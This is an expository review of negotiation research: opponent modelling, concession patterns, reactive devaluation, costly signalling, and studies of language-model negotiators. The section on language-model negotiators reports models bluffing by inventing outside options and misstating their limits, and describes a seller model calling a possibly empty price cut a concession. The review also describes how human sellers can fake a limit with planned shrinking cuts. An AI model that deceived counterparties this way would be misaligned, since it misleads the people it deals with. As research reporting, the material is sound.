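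The number of hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of issues. Five issues with ten possible curves each give 12 million hypotheses, so for larger negotiations Hindriks and Tykhonov had the program learn each weight and curve separately. In a ten-issue version of the police negotiation, the program still made some large unfortunate moves when it started without knowledge of the domain.

### When the opponent does not concede steadily

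Hindriks and Tykhonov admitted that their assumption about concessions "may not always be realistic", but argued that agreement typically requires some concessions. That is true, but the calculation also depends on the pace of the concessions.

Suppose the buyer in the example actually cares most about delivery and has conceded quickly in the hope of a deal. Its bid at time 4 is worth only 0.60 to it, a sacrifice of 0.40. The program predicted a sacrifice of 0.20, so it still assigns 88% probability to the hypothesis that price matters more. It therefore treats a large concession on delivery as a modest one on something the buyer hardly minds. The seller will probably respond with a better price and keep the inconvenient date.

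When a buyer refuses to concede, the program can make a different error and infer that the buyer wants something other than what it keeps asking for. Suppose the buyer keeps repeating its opening bid, which is worth 1 to it, and compare the true hypothesis with a false one under which that bid is worth 0.80, perhaps because the buyer would prefer another date. With σ at 0.1, the first bid favours the true hypothesis by 7.4 to 1. But the program assumes that each later bid will be worth less to the buyer, so the odds are even by the fifth identical bid. The false hypothesis leads by about 20 to 1 after the sixth and by more than 1,000 to 1 after the seventh.

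A larger σ delays these errors, but it also slows correct learning. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggested that a program could detect when its probabilities stay almost uniform, as they might against an erratic opponent, and then hold firm until it receives an acceptable offer. This check would catch neither error, because in both cases the probabilities move far from uniform. Their experiments also didn't test the assumption severely, because every strategy faced an opponent that used Trade-Off. In the version that Hindriks and colleagues later described, Trade-Off concedes a fixed 0.05 whenever it can't make a nice move.

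A program could also treat the opponent's pace of concession as unknown. But the bid at time 4 would then fit a buyer who cares about price and concedes slowly just as well as one who cares about delivery and concedes fast. The program would need more bids to tell the two buyers apart, and it may not get many.

### Shrinking concessions and the other side's limit

Bargainers also want to know the other side's reservation value, the worst deal it would still accept. A seller near its limit has little left to give, so its concessions tend to get smaller. In seven studies, Tey, Schaerer and colleagues tested how 2,311 people responded to this pattern (*The impact of concession patterns on negotiations*, 2021).

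The researchers describe several of these studies in INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*. In one, MBA students negotiated the rent of a flat advertised at $1,500 with a simulated landlord. The landlord came down in equal steps for some students, to $1,400, $1,300 and $1,200, and in shrinking steps for others, to $1,300, $1,225 and $1,200. Each shrinking step was roughly a third the size of the one before, so if the pattern continued, the rent would never fall below about $1,187. If the equal steps continued, it would reach $1,000 after two more rounds. Students who had seen equal steps countered the $1,200 offer with $811 on average, compared with $879 for those who had seen shrinking steps.

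The landlord followed a script that ended at $1,200 in both cases, so neither pattern was evidence of how low it would go. A human seller can fake a limit in the same way, by choosing a stopping price, which may be well above their real limit, and planning backwards so that each cut is smaller than the one before. With $200 to give away, the seller could offer cuts of $100, $60, $30 and $10 instead of four cuts of $50.

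Concessions should not shrink too abruptly. When participants haggled over a laptop priced at $1,500, their final offers averaged $909 after equal concessions, $957 after concessions that shrank slowly, $975 after ones that shrank moderately, and $937 after a huge first concession followed by tiny ones. In a supplementary study, calling the final offer a "bottom line" strengthened the effect of shrinking concessions.

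A study of signing bonuses found a much bigger difference. Recruiters raised an offer from $20,000 to $23,000 either in three shrinking steps or all at once. Candidates then asked for an average of $23,650 after the shrinking steps and $28,161 after the single increase. The two groups also saw different numbers of concessions, so the shrinking may not account for the whole gap.

How much a buyer should infer from shrinking concessions depends on how much more often sellers near their limit make them than sellers who are only pretending to be. When Tey and colleagues asked 150 experienced professionals to plan four rounds of offers, only 6% chose shrinking concessions, while 40% chose equal ones. If few sellers plan to shrink their concessions, the pattern is some evidence of a real limit. But business schools teach the tactic, so it is weaker evidence when the seller has had that training.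 A bluffer can also use it about as easily as an honest seller, so the pattern doesn't reliably distinguish them. The researchers found that people could protect themselves against the tactic by thinking of a target before the negotiation started.

The timing of concessions is ambiguous too. Hindriks and Tykhonov assumed an opponent that approaches its reservation value only as the deadline nears. If such a bargainer stops at some price early on, that price is weak evidence of its limit. A refusal in the last minutes is stronger evidence, but it may also come from someone who planned from the start to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

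### Explaining an unprompted concession

A buyer is likely to wonder why a seller cuts the price without asking for anything in return. The seller may want to finish quickly, have little ambition, or hope that the buyer will reciprocate. In *Unilateral concessions from the other party*, Kwon and Weingart (2004) studied how people explain such concessions, first with scenarios and then in a role-playing experiment. They varied whether the other party conceded immediately, gradually or after a delay, and whether it attributed the concession to the negotiator's skill or to outside constraints.

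In the scenarios, the timing of a concession affected people's satisfaction with the partner and the outcome, and how much they valued the object they were bargaining over. The timing and the stated reason together influenced people's explanations for the concession, which in turn affected their satisfaction and their judgments of the negotiation. The role-playing experiment replicated only some of these findings. Timing may affect the object's perceived value because it gives buyers a clue about quality. For example, a buyer who is unsure what a used car is worth could reasonably suspect a fault if the seller drops the price at once.

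Recipients also respond to being given credit. In *Acknowledging The Other Side In Negotiation* (2008), students who favoured legalising marijuana each bargained face to face with someone working for the experimenters who posed as an opponent of legalisation. When this person credited the student with helping to bring about a concession, the student thought the concession was larger, was more likely to accept it and liked the person more. An explanation that lets people feel they won a concession may therefore make them less suspicious of it.

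### Reactive devaluation

People sometimes think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, and much of the research on it goes back to Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger. They quoted an American congressman, Floyd Spence, on SALT, the arms limitation talks with the Soviet Union. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their best interests, and that such a treaty "cannot be in our best interest".

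Spence treated the negotiation as a fixed pie, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. If that were so, every move would be a concession, a selfish move or a silent one. A buyer who believes this will mistake every unfortunate move for a selfish one, assuming that the seller gains whatever the buyer loses.

Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, found that negotiators tend to judge the same proposal more negatively after the other party has offered it than before (cited in Malhotra and Ginges, 2010, *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*). Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, looked for this effect in a violent conflict. In their first study, they showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Participants rated the same plan less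 favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from their own government.

In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when Maoz and colleagues attributed it to the opposing side. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" also thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks' reaction suggests people can devalue a proposal from their own government if they distrust its politics.

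Malhotra and Ginges did not find the effect when they asked a related question. In 2006, interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis about the Geneva Accords, a two-state agreement that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated. They asked participants to imagine that polls showed most Israelis supporting the accords or opposing them, or that there was no polling information, and did the same for Palestinian opinion. More participants said they would vote for the accords when most Israelis supported them (57%) than when most opposed them (39%). Palestinian opinion made no significant difference to the vote (48% in favour when most Palestinians supported the accords and 52% when most opposed them) or to how good participants thought the accords were for Israel.

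Malhotra and Ginges argued that people also want an agreement that both sides will carry out, and so prefer one that both like or dislike equally. In those cases, 55% of participants would vote for the accords, compared with 46% in the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most surprisingly, when most Israelis opposed an agreement, only 36% of participants would vote for it if most Palestinians supported it, but 52% would if most Palestinians opposed it too.

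This study does not refute Maoz and colleagues. The imaginary polls had only a small effect on what participants believed. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords was 3.5 when the poll reported a majority in favour and 3.0 when it reported a majority against. The two papers also differ in what they tested, and an adversary's approval of a jointly negotiated deal may arouse less suspicion than a proposal the adversary wrote.

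### When an offer's source is good evidence

A negotiator can rationally value an offer less because of who made it. Suppose a buyer thinks a technical clause is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to them. The seller understands the clause and gains whenever the buyer loses. If the seller would include it 80% of the time when it is bad for the buyer and 20% of the time when it is good, then a clause that appears in the contract is 80% likely to be bad, and its expected value to the buyer falls from 0 to −6.

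This inference depends on uncertainty about the terms and on a conflict of interests. A buyer who knows that the clause is worth +10 has no reason to mark it down because the seller proposed it. When both sides want the same thing, as the police union and the city did about the commissioner, the other side's approval counts in favour of a term. Malhotra and Ginges accept that using an adversary's support as evidence can be reasonable, but they cite experiments in which people went too far, devaluing offers that had little or no ambiguity or that came from parties they did not regard as opponents.

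An offer can also give its recipient a reason to hold out without becoming less valuable. Once the seller has offered $9,400, the buyer knows that the seller will go at least that low and may sensibly ask for more. The goods are still as good a deal at $9,400 as they would have been the day before. A study that records only whether people accept an offer can't distinguish those who value it less from those who are holding out for more. The second study by Maoz and colleagues is better evidence of devaluation in this respect, because it reported how good or bad participants thought a proposal was for their own people.

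When an offer contains promises, its value also depends on who makes it. A delivery date is worth less from a seller who often misses deadlines, however clear the contract is. An opponent's enthusiasm can make an agreement more valuable, because a party that likes a deal is more likely to carry it out.

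## How language-model negotiators read and answer concessions

A negotiator who receives a concession has to recognize it, work out why the other side made it, and choose a response. An agent can do one of these well and another badly. For example, it may know exactly what a car dealer wants and still concede it without getting anything in return. Most tests of language-model bargaining record only whether the parties reached a deal and how good it was, so they can't show which step went wrong. Several studies from 2026 look at what happens during the negotiation.

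### Noticing that an offer gives ground

When the parties bargain over price alone, an agent can notice a concession by comparing two offers. When they bargain over several terms, it also needs to know how much each side values each term. Researchers have mostly tested agents' knowledge of these preferences rather than their ability to notice concessions.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery time, trade-in allowance, warranty and colour. Each agent's private utility was a weighted sum of these terms, with new weights drawn for every negotiation. Two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B played buyer and seller, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1-671B. In some negotiations the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

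Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. Another language model read this reasoning and extracted each belief about the other side, such as that the seller wanted a later delivery. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and got the direction of the preference right. Informed buyers passed about 0.7 accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly. But the informed agents' instructions listed the other side's preferences, so their accuracy mainly shows that they used the list in their reasoning. Agents without the list were less accurate but still did better than chance, which is better evidence that the models can infer preferences from the bargaining itself.

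An agent can also learn from what the other side says. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, extended the Bayesian opponent model of Hindriks and Tykhonov, which learns from offers alone. In the new version, GPT-4.1 reduces each utterance to a target, such as an issue or a comparison between two options, and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". The program then calculates how probable the statement would be under each hypothesis about the speaker's priorities. If a hypothesis gives issue *x* the weight *wₓ*, the probability that the speaker expresses a preference for that issue is

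*wₓ* / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *w_M*).

For each hypothesis, the program multiplies the probability of the speaker's remark by the probability of the speaker's offer. In the earlier example of a buyer who might care more about price or about delivery, one bid was 7.4 times as probable if price mattered more. Suppose the buyer adds that price is the main concern. The two hypotheses give price a weight of ⅔ and ⅓, so the remark is twice as probable under the first. This raises the odds that price matters more to about 15 to 1, and the probability from 88% to 94%.

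Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a negotiation among six parties over a sports facility, where only 3 of the 720 possible deals met everyone's minimum. When all the agents used it, all six parties agreed in 62% of 500 runs, compared with 56% when they learned from offers alone and 37% when they had no separate method for estimating preferences. Learning from words as well as offers made little difference when only the leading party estimated preferences (46% against 45%). It also slightly reduced the share of runs in which at least five parties agreed, from 92% to 89%.

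The method assumes that speakers are "broadly truthful". If the buyer in the example cares most about delivery but talks about price as a bluff, the remark pushes the program further towards the wrong answer. The calculation also treats offers and remarks as independent evidence, so when a bluffer's offers match the bluff, it counts the same deception twice. Konishi and colleagues suggested giving remarks less weight when they don't fit the speaker's offers, but a consistent bluffer would pass that check. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some language models bluffed by inventing outside options to strengthen their position, o4-mini most of all.

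### Inferring why the other side gave ground

To test whether a model can explain a concession, researchers need an opponent whose reasons they know. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built such an opponent for TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model bargains with a program over a single price. The program's limit, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden.

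Apart from some random noise, a seller program that last asked for *p* and has a limit of *r* next asks for

*p* − λ(*p* − *r*),

where λ is the share of the remaining distance that it gives up. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ. An aggressive stance lowers it, and so do large recent concessions by the model, which the program exploits.

The same concession can have different causes. Suppose a seller's λ is the fraction of the remaining distance to its limit that it concedes with each offer. A seller at $80 with a limit of $50 and a λ of 0.2 comes down to $74, and so does one with a limit of $60 and a λ of 0.3. If λ stays the same, their next offers are $69.20 and $69.80, so even after two concessions a buyer can barely tell a patient seller with plenty left to give from a hurried one much closer to its limit.

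The program sets its price first, and the wording never changes it. The program then draws a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (concede, hold or pressure), and GPT-5.2 writes a message to match. A conceding posture is more likely when the program's stance is conciliatory or its price cut is large, and a pressuring posture is more likely when its stance is aggressive or the deadline is near. The message is therefore imperfect evidence of the reasons behind an offer. For comparison, some versions of the program always use noncommittal wording.

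Zhang and colleagues had 13 models each negotiate 1,800 times with a program and estimate its hidden properties. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Every round brought new evidence, but the leading models' combined error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, and most of it came from misjudging the program's stance. Grok 4.20 had the smallest error but earned only middling results, so more accurate estimates did not guarantee a better deal.

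Zhang and colleagues found that all 13 models won a smaller share of the surplus (the gap between the two parties' limits) when the wording was informative than when it was noncommittal. The loss ranged from about one percentage point for GPT-5.4 to more than six for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models.

The researchers also removed all messages for three models. Claude Opus 4.6's share rose from 67.0% to 70.6%, Grok 4.20's from 58.8% to 63.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 18.8% to 21.6%. Only Grok's rise was statistically significant overall, though Claude's was also significant among completed deals.

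The models were therefore responding to more than price. Zhang and colleagues think that warm wording led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle. But these comparisons average over friendly, neutral and hostile messages. They don't isolate cases where the tone conflicts with the offer, such as a warm message with a stingy offer or a harsh message with a generous one, so they can't show which of the two a model follows.

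Wording mattered less when the models could see what a product normally sells for. In a version with real price histories from Amazon, the loss shrank for all eleven models tested and disappeared for three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference price gave the models something firmer to rely on than the opponent's words. But this version also had a much wider range of possible prices, which may explain part of the difference.

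A designer can also use a rule to limit the influence of tone. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) had 66 people negotiate with a humanoid robot that took account of their facial expressions and their offers. The robot gives the expression a weight of *P*² and the offers a weight of 1 − *P*², where *P* measures how often the person has changed course after the robot did. *P* stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so the expression's weight ranges from about 6%, for an unresponsive person, to about 56%. The experiment compared two ways of reading faces and used this rule with both, so it doesn't show whether the rule helps.

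People can sometimes learn the reason for a concession by asking. According to *LLM Rationalis?*, active listening and empathetic probing made up 30% of the strategies that human bargainers used, but less than 5% for every model in the study (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini).

### Answering a concession

An agent that knows the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms it cares little about in exchange for something it values. Cosentino and colleagues told their informed agents to make such trades, and never to concede something the other side wanted without getting something in return. The results for Qwen3 are below. A utility of 0 is no better than no deal, and 1 is the agent's ideal outcome.

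| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When sellers knew the buyer's priorities, they did worse on average, buyers did better, and more negotiations failed. These averages may leave out the failed negotiations, as those in the study's other experiment do. If so, counting each failure as 0 leaves the buyer's average almost unchanged (0.57 without the information and 0.56 with it) and makes the seller's drop larger (from 0.39 to 0.31). With DeepSeek-R1, the seller's information again helped the buyer and not the seller, but it didn't lead to more failures.

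Cosentino and colleagues then scored each change that an agent made to its offer. One score adds up the movement towards what the agent believes the other side wants. The other, called own gain, measures what the agent gets in the same offer:

*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(θₖ) · Δₖ.

The sum covers the agent's *K* most important terms. Δₖ is the change in term *k*, with each term scaled from 0 to 1, and sign(θₖ) is +1 if the agent wants more of it and −1 if it wants less. Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance. If it lowers the price by 0.1 and the allowance by 0.2, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.05. If it lowers only the price, its own gain is −0.05.

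When agents moved towards what they thought the other side wanted, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. If only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. The score doesn't count what a seller gets back in the round after a concession, but the final contracts suggest that sellers didn't gain later either. When the parties wanted different vehicle types, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. When sellers gave way on the vehicle type or interior, the average price was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer gave way.

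In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed but had little to do with how much either agent cared about price. The opening price was therefore not just a reflection of the agents' priorities. The agents seem to have started from the first number and adjusted it, without working out which trades would serve them best.

The researchers tried to fix this by making both agents plan a trade before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package of the two. Among informed Qwen3 agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they did reach were no more efficient, meaning no closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing. In one negotiation, each side proposed a reasonable exchange, but the seller's plan undid the buyer's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment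 if the seller would allow $7,000 for the trade-in, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

Some of the agents' generosity may come from their instructions, which told them that making a deal was important and urged them to converge in later rounds. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models won a larger share of the surplus as sellers than as buyers, so language models are not always weak sellers.

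TERMS-Bench also shows that knowing an opponent's hidden properties can help an agent when knowing only their probabilities does not. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal reference program. When Zhang and colleagues revealed the properties themselves, Claude did better than the reference program. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing either way. In a negotiation over price alone, an agent that knows the other side's limit has an obvious target. The ranked list in the car sale may have helped the agents so little because it gave no limit and they needed a plan across ten terms to use it.

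Agents can also concede too much when the other side resists. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small language model dividing hats, balls and books with an opponent. Hats and balls were worth 5 each to the model and books were worth nothing, but it settled for a single book when the opponent resisted. Training the model to imitate example negotiations raised its rate of excessive concessions to 29.4% in one test. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, made it more selective about what it gave up.

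### Simulating the opponent's reply

An agent can answer a concession better without retraining if it predicts how the opponent will react to each possible reply. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash bargain 20 times over an item that cost the seller 43, with the buyer able to pay up to 63. Although the agents could see the full record of earlier negotiations, they mostly did no better in the last five than in the first five.

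In one method, the agent drafts five replies, each using a different strategy. Another copy of the language model reads the record, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation after each draft and sends the draft with the best simulated result. Liu and colleagues proved that errors in the simulated opponent add up no faster than linearly over the remaining turns. If its probabilities are off by at most 5 percentage points at each of four remaining turns, the predicted reward is off by at most 20% of the maximum.

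In further tests, three more models used the method against Gemini-2.5-Flash. The table gives each model's gain in average reward over its ordinary play, next to the gain from the best alternative method.

| Model | Buyer, simulation | Buyer, best alternative | Seller, simulation | Seller, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.02 | 2.02 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3 | 10.04 | 4.06 | 18.54 | 18.10 |
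| Llama-3.3 | 4.80 | 0.30 | 14.74 | 10.64 |

Simulation clearly helped Qwen3 and Llama-3.3 as buyers. For Claude, its advantage over the alternatives was within the margin of error, and for sellers using Claude or Qwen3, the best alternative did almost as well as simulation. More thinking time was not a reliable substitute, since it slightly lowered Qwen3's results as a buyer.

The simulation can predict a concession without explaining it. If an opponent that cuts its price early usually cuts it again, the agent can hold firm without knowing whether the opponent is in a hurry or started with an inflated price. But the agent needs a record of the opponent's behaviour, which it won't have at a first meeting. Liu and colleagues also told the simulated opponent, when unsure, to lean towards replies that favour the agent. This encourages the agent to explore, but in a single negotiation it could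 lead the agent to wait for a concession that never comes.

### Fake and empty concessions

A search found no direct tests of whether language models can detect a fake or empty concession. The closest work measures lying. In *PieArena* (2026), a separate language model judges whether negotiators misstated their limits or invented facts, such as an instruction from a boss. The judge can see both sides' private instructions, but a negotiator facing a false "final offer" can see only its own, so the judge's verdicts don't show whether the other negotiator noticed the lie.

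Zhang and colleagues quote a negotiation in which the seller made an empty concession. Claude Opus 4.6 was selling to a program that would pay at most 82.6. It opened at 88, came down to 83 and then to 79, which it called "another concession on my part". The program accepted, and Claude won 89% of the surplus. The cut from 88 to 83 counts as a concession, but the buyer couldn't have accepted either price. Claude didn't know the buyer's limit, so it may not have meant the cut to be empty. A seller who deliberately starts far above any realistic price can make many such cuts and ask for something in return each time.

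TERMS-Bench records both the program's price and its posture, so it could support a direct test. Researchers could compare the models' replies in rounds where the message sounds conceding but the price hardly moves with their replies in rounds where the price falls a lot.

Some concessions prove empty only after the parties have signed. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating tariffs and shares of one another's trade. An exporter can sign deals it can't fulfill. If it can produce 100 units but has promised 80 to each of two equally ranked partners, each gets 50. GPT-4o-mini agents told only to reason step by step reached agreement 75% of the time, but their countries ended with an economic score of 57.1 out of 100. The researchers' own agent, TACTIC, which uses the same model, reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8.

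TACTIC keeps a profile of each partner and lowers the reliability rating of a partner that delivers less than it agreed to, however cooperative it sounds. The researchers wrote the formula that lowers the rating, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini would trust the partner less on its own. Over 20 successive games, TACTIC's score rose to 73.2, compared with 65.2 for a version that started each game from scratch. The full version also carried over its memories and strategy, so the reliability ratings alone don't explain the difference.

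The formula counts a failed delivery however friendly the partner sounds, and it also includes what the partner signs and how its demands change. But the resulting rating doesn't show whether an exporter knowingly promised too much or lost capacity in an unexpected energy crisis. It may be good enough for choosing next year's supplier, but it is a poor guide to whether the original concession was sincere.

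## Signals and when to believe them

A negotiator who hears that a price is final, or sees a rival pull back its troops, has to decide how much to believe. The political scientist Robert Jervis addressed this problem by distinguishing signals from indices. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis held that states can send signals with little effort, while indices take too much effort to fake or are too closely tied to the state's characteristics. A state can send a signal whatever it intends to do. Observers believe an index because the state seems unable to manipulate it.

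*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) quotes Jervis's view that President Kennedy's naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 "could have been a bluff". Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received this report just before he decided to propose a peaceful settlement. The Soviets had less reason to think the hospital order was a bluff, because they learned of it through intelligence and not from an announcement.

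An index is only as reliable as the observer's guess about what the other side can manipulate. If Kennedy's staff had expected Soviet intelligence to hear about the hospitals, they could have issued the order to influence the Soviets. Shrinking concessions, when used as an index of a seller's limit, have the same weakness because the seller can plan them in advance.

### Costs that only a sincere sender will pay

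The economist Michael Spence worked out when a receiver can trust a signal that anyone is able to send. In Spence's example, employers can't see how able applicants are, but they can see their education, and studying costs able people less. Let *c_H* be the cost of a diploma to able applicants, *c_L* its cost to the others, and *w_H* − *w_L* the extra wage that employers pay people they think are able. In the notation of *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026), the diploma can separate the two groups if

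*c_H* ≤ *w_H* − *w_L* ≤ *c_L*.

Suppose the extra wage from a diploma is worth $20,000, and a diploma costs able applicants $12,000 and less able applicants $30,000. Able applicants gain $8,000 by getting one and less able applicants would lose $10,000, so only able applicants get diplomas. If a diploma cost everyone $12,000, everyone would want one, and employers couldn't use it to identify able applicants. If it cost everyone $30,000, nobody would get one. A signal is therefore believable only if sending it is worthwhile for sincere senders but not for insincere ones, which expense alone doesn't ensure.

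Both groups in Spence's example gain the same amount from convincing the employer, but in a conflict the gains may differ. A state planning a surprise attack could gain much more from seeming peaceful than a peaceful state would. An observer could use a peaceful step to tell the two apart only if the aggressor would lose more by taking it than it would gain from seeming peaceful.

Meeting the condition makes honest signalling possible but doesn't guarantee it. If employers ignored diplomas, nobody would pay for one to impress them, and employers would have no reason to start considering diplomas. As in Lewis's signalling game, the two sides still have to settle on what the signal means.

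Designers can sometimes make lying less worthwhile. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies this idea to networks in which AI agents advertise their abilities to one another. When advertising takes no effort and carries no penalty, an unreliable agent can copy a reliable agent's claims. Tests and records of past performance penalize exaggeration, and honest advertising becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds what an agent could gain by exaggerating. The tests must also be light enough a burden for honest agents to accept.

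### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending money they won't get back whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops. They can also tie their own hands with an act that harms them only if they later back down. A public threat does this if voters or other domestic audiences punish leaders who don't follow through. Fearon called these penalties audience costs.

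A leader who means to fight doesn't expect to incur audience costs, but a bluffer might. Suppose a successful bluff is worth 10 to a leader, and the rival gives way 60% of the time. When the rival stands firm, the leader backs down and incurs the audience cost. The bluff gains 6 on average and loses 0.4 times the audience cost, so it is no longer worthwhile once that cost exceeds 15. The more readily the rival believes threats, the higher the audience cost needed to deter a bluff. If the rival gives way 90% of the time, that cost has to exceed 90.

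In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by sinking costs or by tying their hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilisation does both, because it costs money and raises the chance of winning a war. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. The historical evidence for audience costs is thin. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found "little evidence" that these costs played a crucial role in any of them.

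Quek noticed that sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ both in when the sender incurs them and in whether they depend on carrying out the threat. The other two combinations of these features give two more mechanisms.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on follow-through? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a base abroad |
| Installment | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
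| Reducible | Now | Yes, following through recovers some of it | Building bomb shelters |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only backing down costs anything | Threatening war in public |

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults. Each read that country X had threatened war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried one of these kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable with every mechanism, but a cost of 2 did so only if it was reducible. This may help explain why states often send signals that seem to carry little cost. Fallout shelters, for example, cost little compared with a war but make one less costly to fight.

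The participants were outsiders judging two imaginary countries, and a government under threat might judge differently. In an earlier experiment, Quek had people play a game as senders and receivers. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers were just as likely to give way without this signal as with it.

### Updating on a withdrawal

Few signals separate sincere and insincere senders completely. A receiver usually has to estimate how much more often a sincere sender would act in a certain way. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a rival is conciliatory and a 0.7 probability that it is hostile. A conciliatory rival would withdraw troops from the border with probability 0.8, and a hostile one with probability 0.2. If the rival withdraws, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is conciliatory as

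(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Now suppose the rival sends a friendly message instead, which either type would send with probability 0.9. The probability is then

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3,

so the message changes nothing. It is what the government should expect from a conciliatory rival, but it is equally what it should expect from a hostile one. The absence of a withdrawal, on the other hand, is informative and lowers the probability to about 0.10.

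The result depends heavily on how often a hostile rival would withdraw. If it would do so half the time, perhaps to rest its troops, a withdrawal raises the estimate only to 0.41. A hostile rival that learns that withdrawals win trust also has a reason to make more of them. If it withdraws as often as a conciliatory one, a withdrawal no longer changes the estimate.

Repeating a signal doesn't necessarily make it more credible. A second withdrawal would raise the estimate from 0.63 to 0.87 if a hostile rival decided independently each time whether to withdraw. But a rival that withdrew once as a trick will probably do it again, so the second withdrawal should count for less than the first.

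### When cheap talk informs

Cheap talk consists of messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that it can still be informative if the sender and receiver want nearly the same thing. Suppose an envoy knows how much aid a country needs, which is equally likely to be any amount on a scale from 0 to 1. The donor wants to give exactly what the country needs, and the envoy wants 0.12 more. The donor can't rely on an exact figure, because the envoy would inflate it.

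However, two rough messages can work. If the envoy reports "low" for any need below 0.26 and "high" for the rest, the donor gives 0.13 or 0.63, the middle of each range. When the country needs 0.20, the envoy would like 0.32. Saying "low" brings 0.19 too little and saying "high" brings 0.31 too much, so the envoy prefers to tell the truth. At a need of exactly 0.26, the envoy wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two amounts, so both messages are equally good for the envoy.

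The envoy can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this model to test how honest language-model advisers are, gives the maximum number of distinct messages for several degrees of bias.

| How much more than the receiver the sender wants | Distinct messages |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |

With a bias of *b*, the boundary between "low" and "high" falls at ½ − 2*b*. At a bias of 0.25 the boundary reaches zero, and the sender can no longer credibly distinguish even "low" from "high". Economists call the result babbling, because the sender's words no longer depend on the facts and the receiver does best to ignore them.

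Promises are a different kind of cheap talk because they concern what the speaker will do. In a 1996 survey, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin asked whether a speaker would want to keep a promise if the listener believed it, and whether the speaker would want it believed only if it was true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A speaker whose promise to cooperate is believed does better by breaking it, so the listener should ignore the promise.

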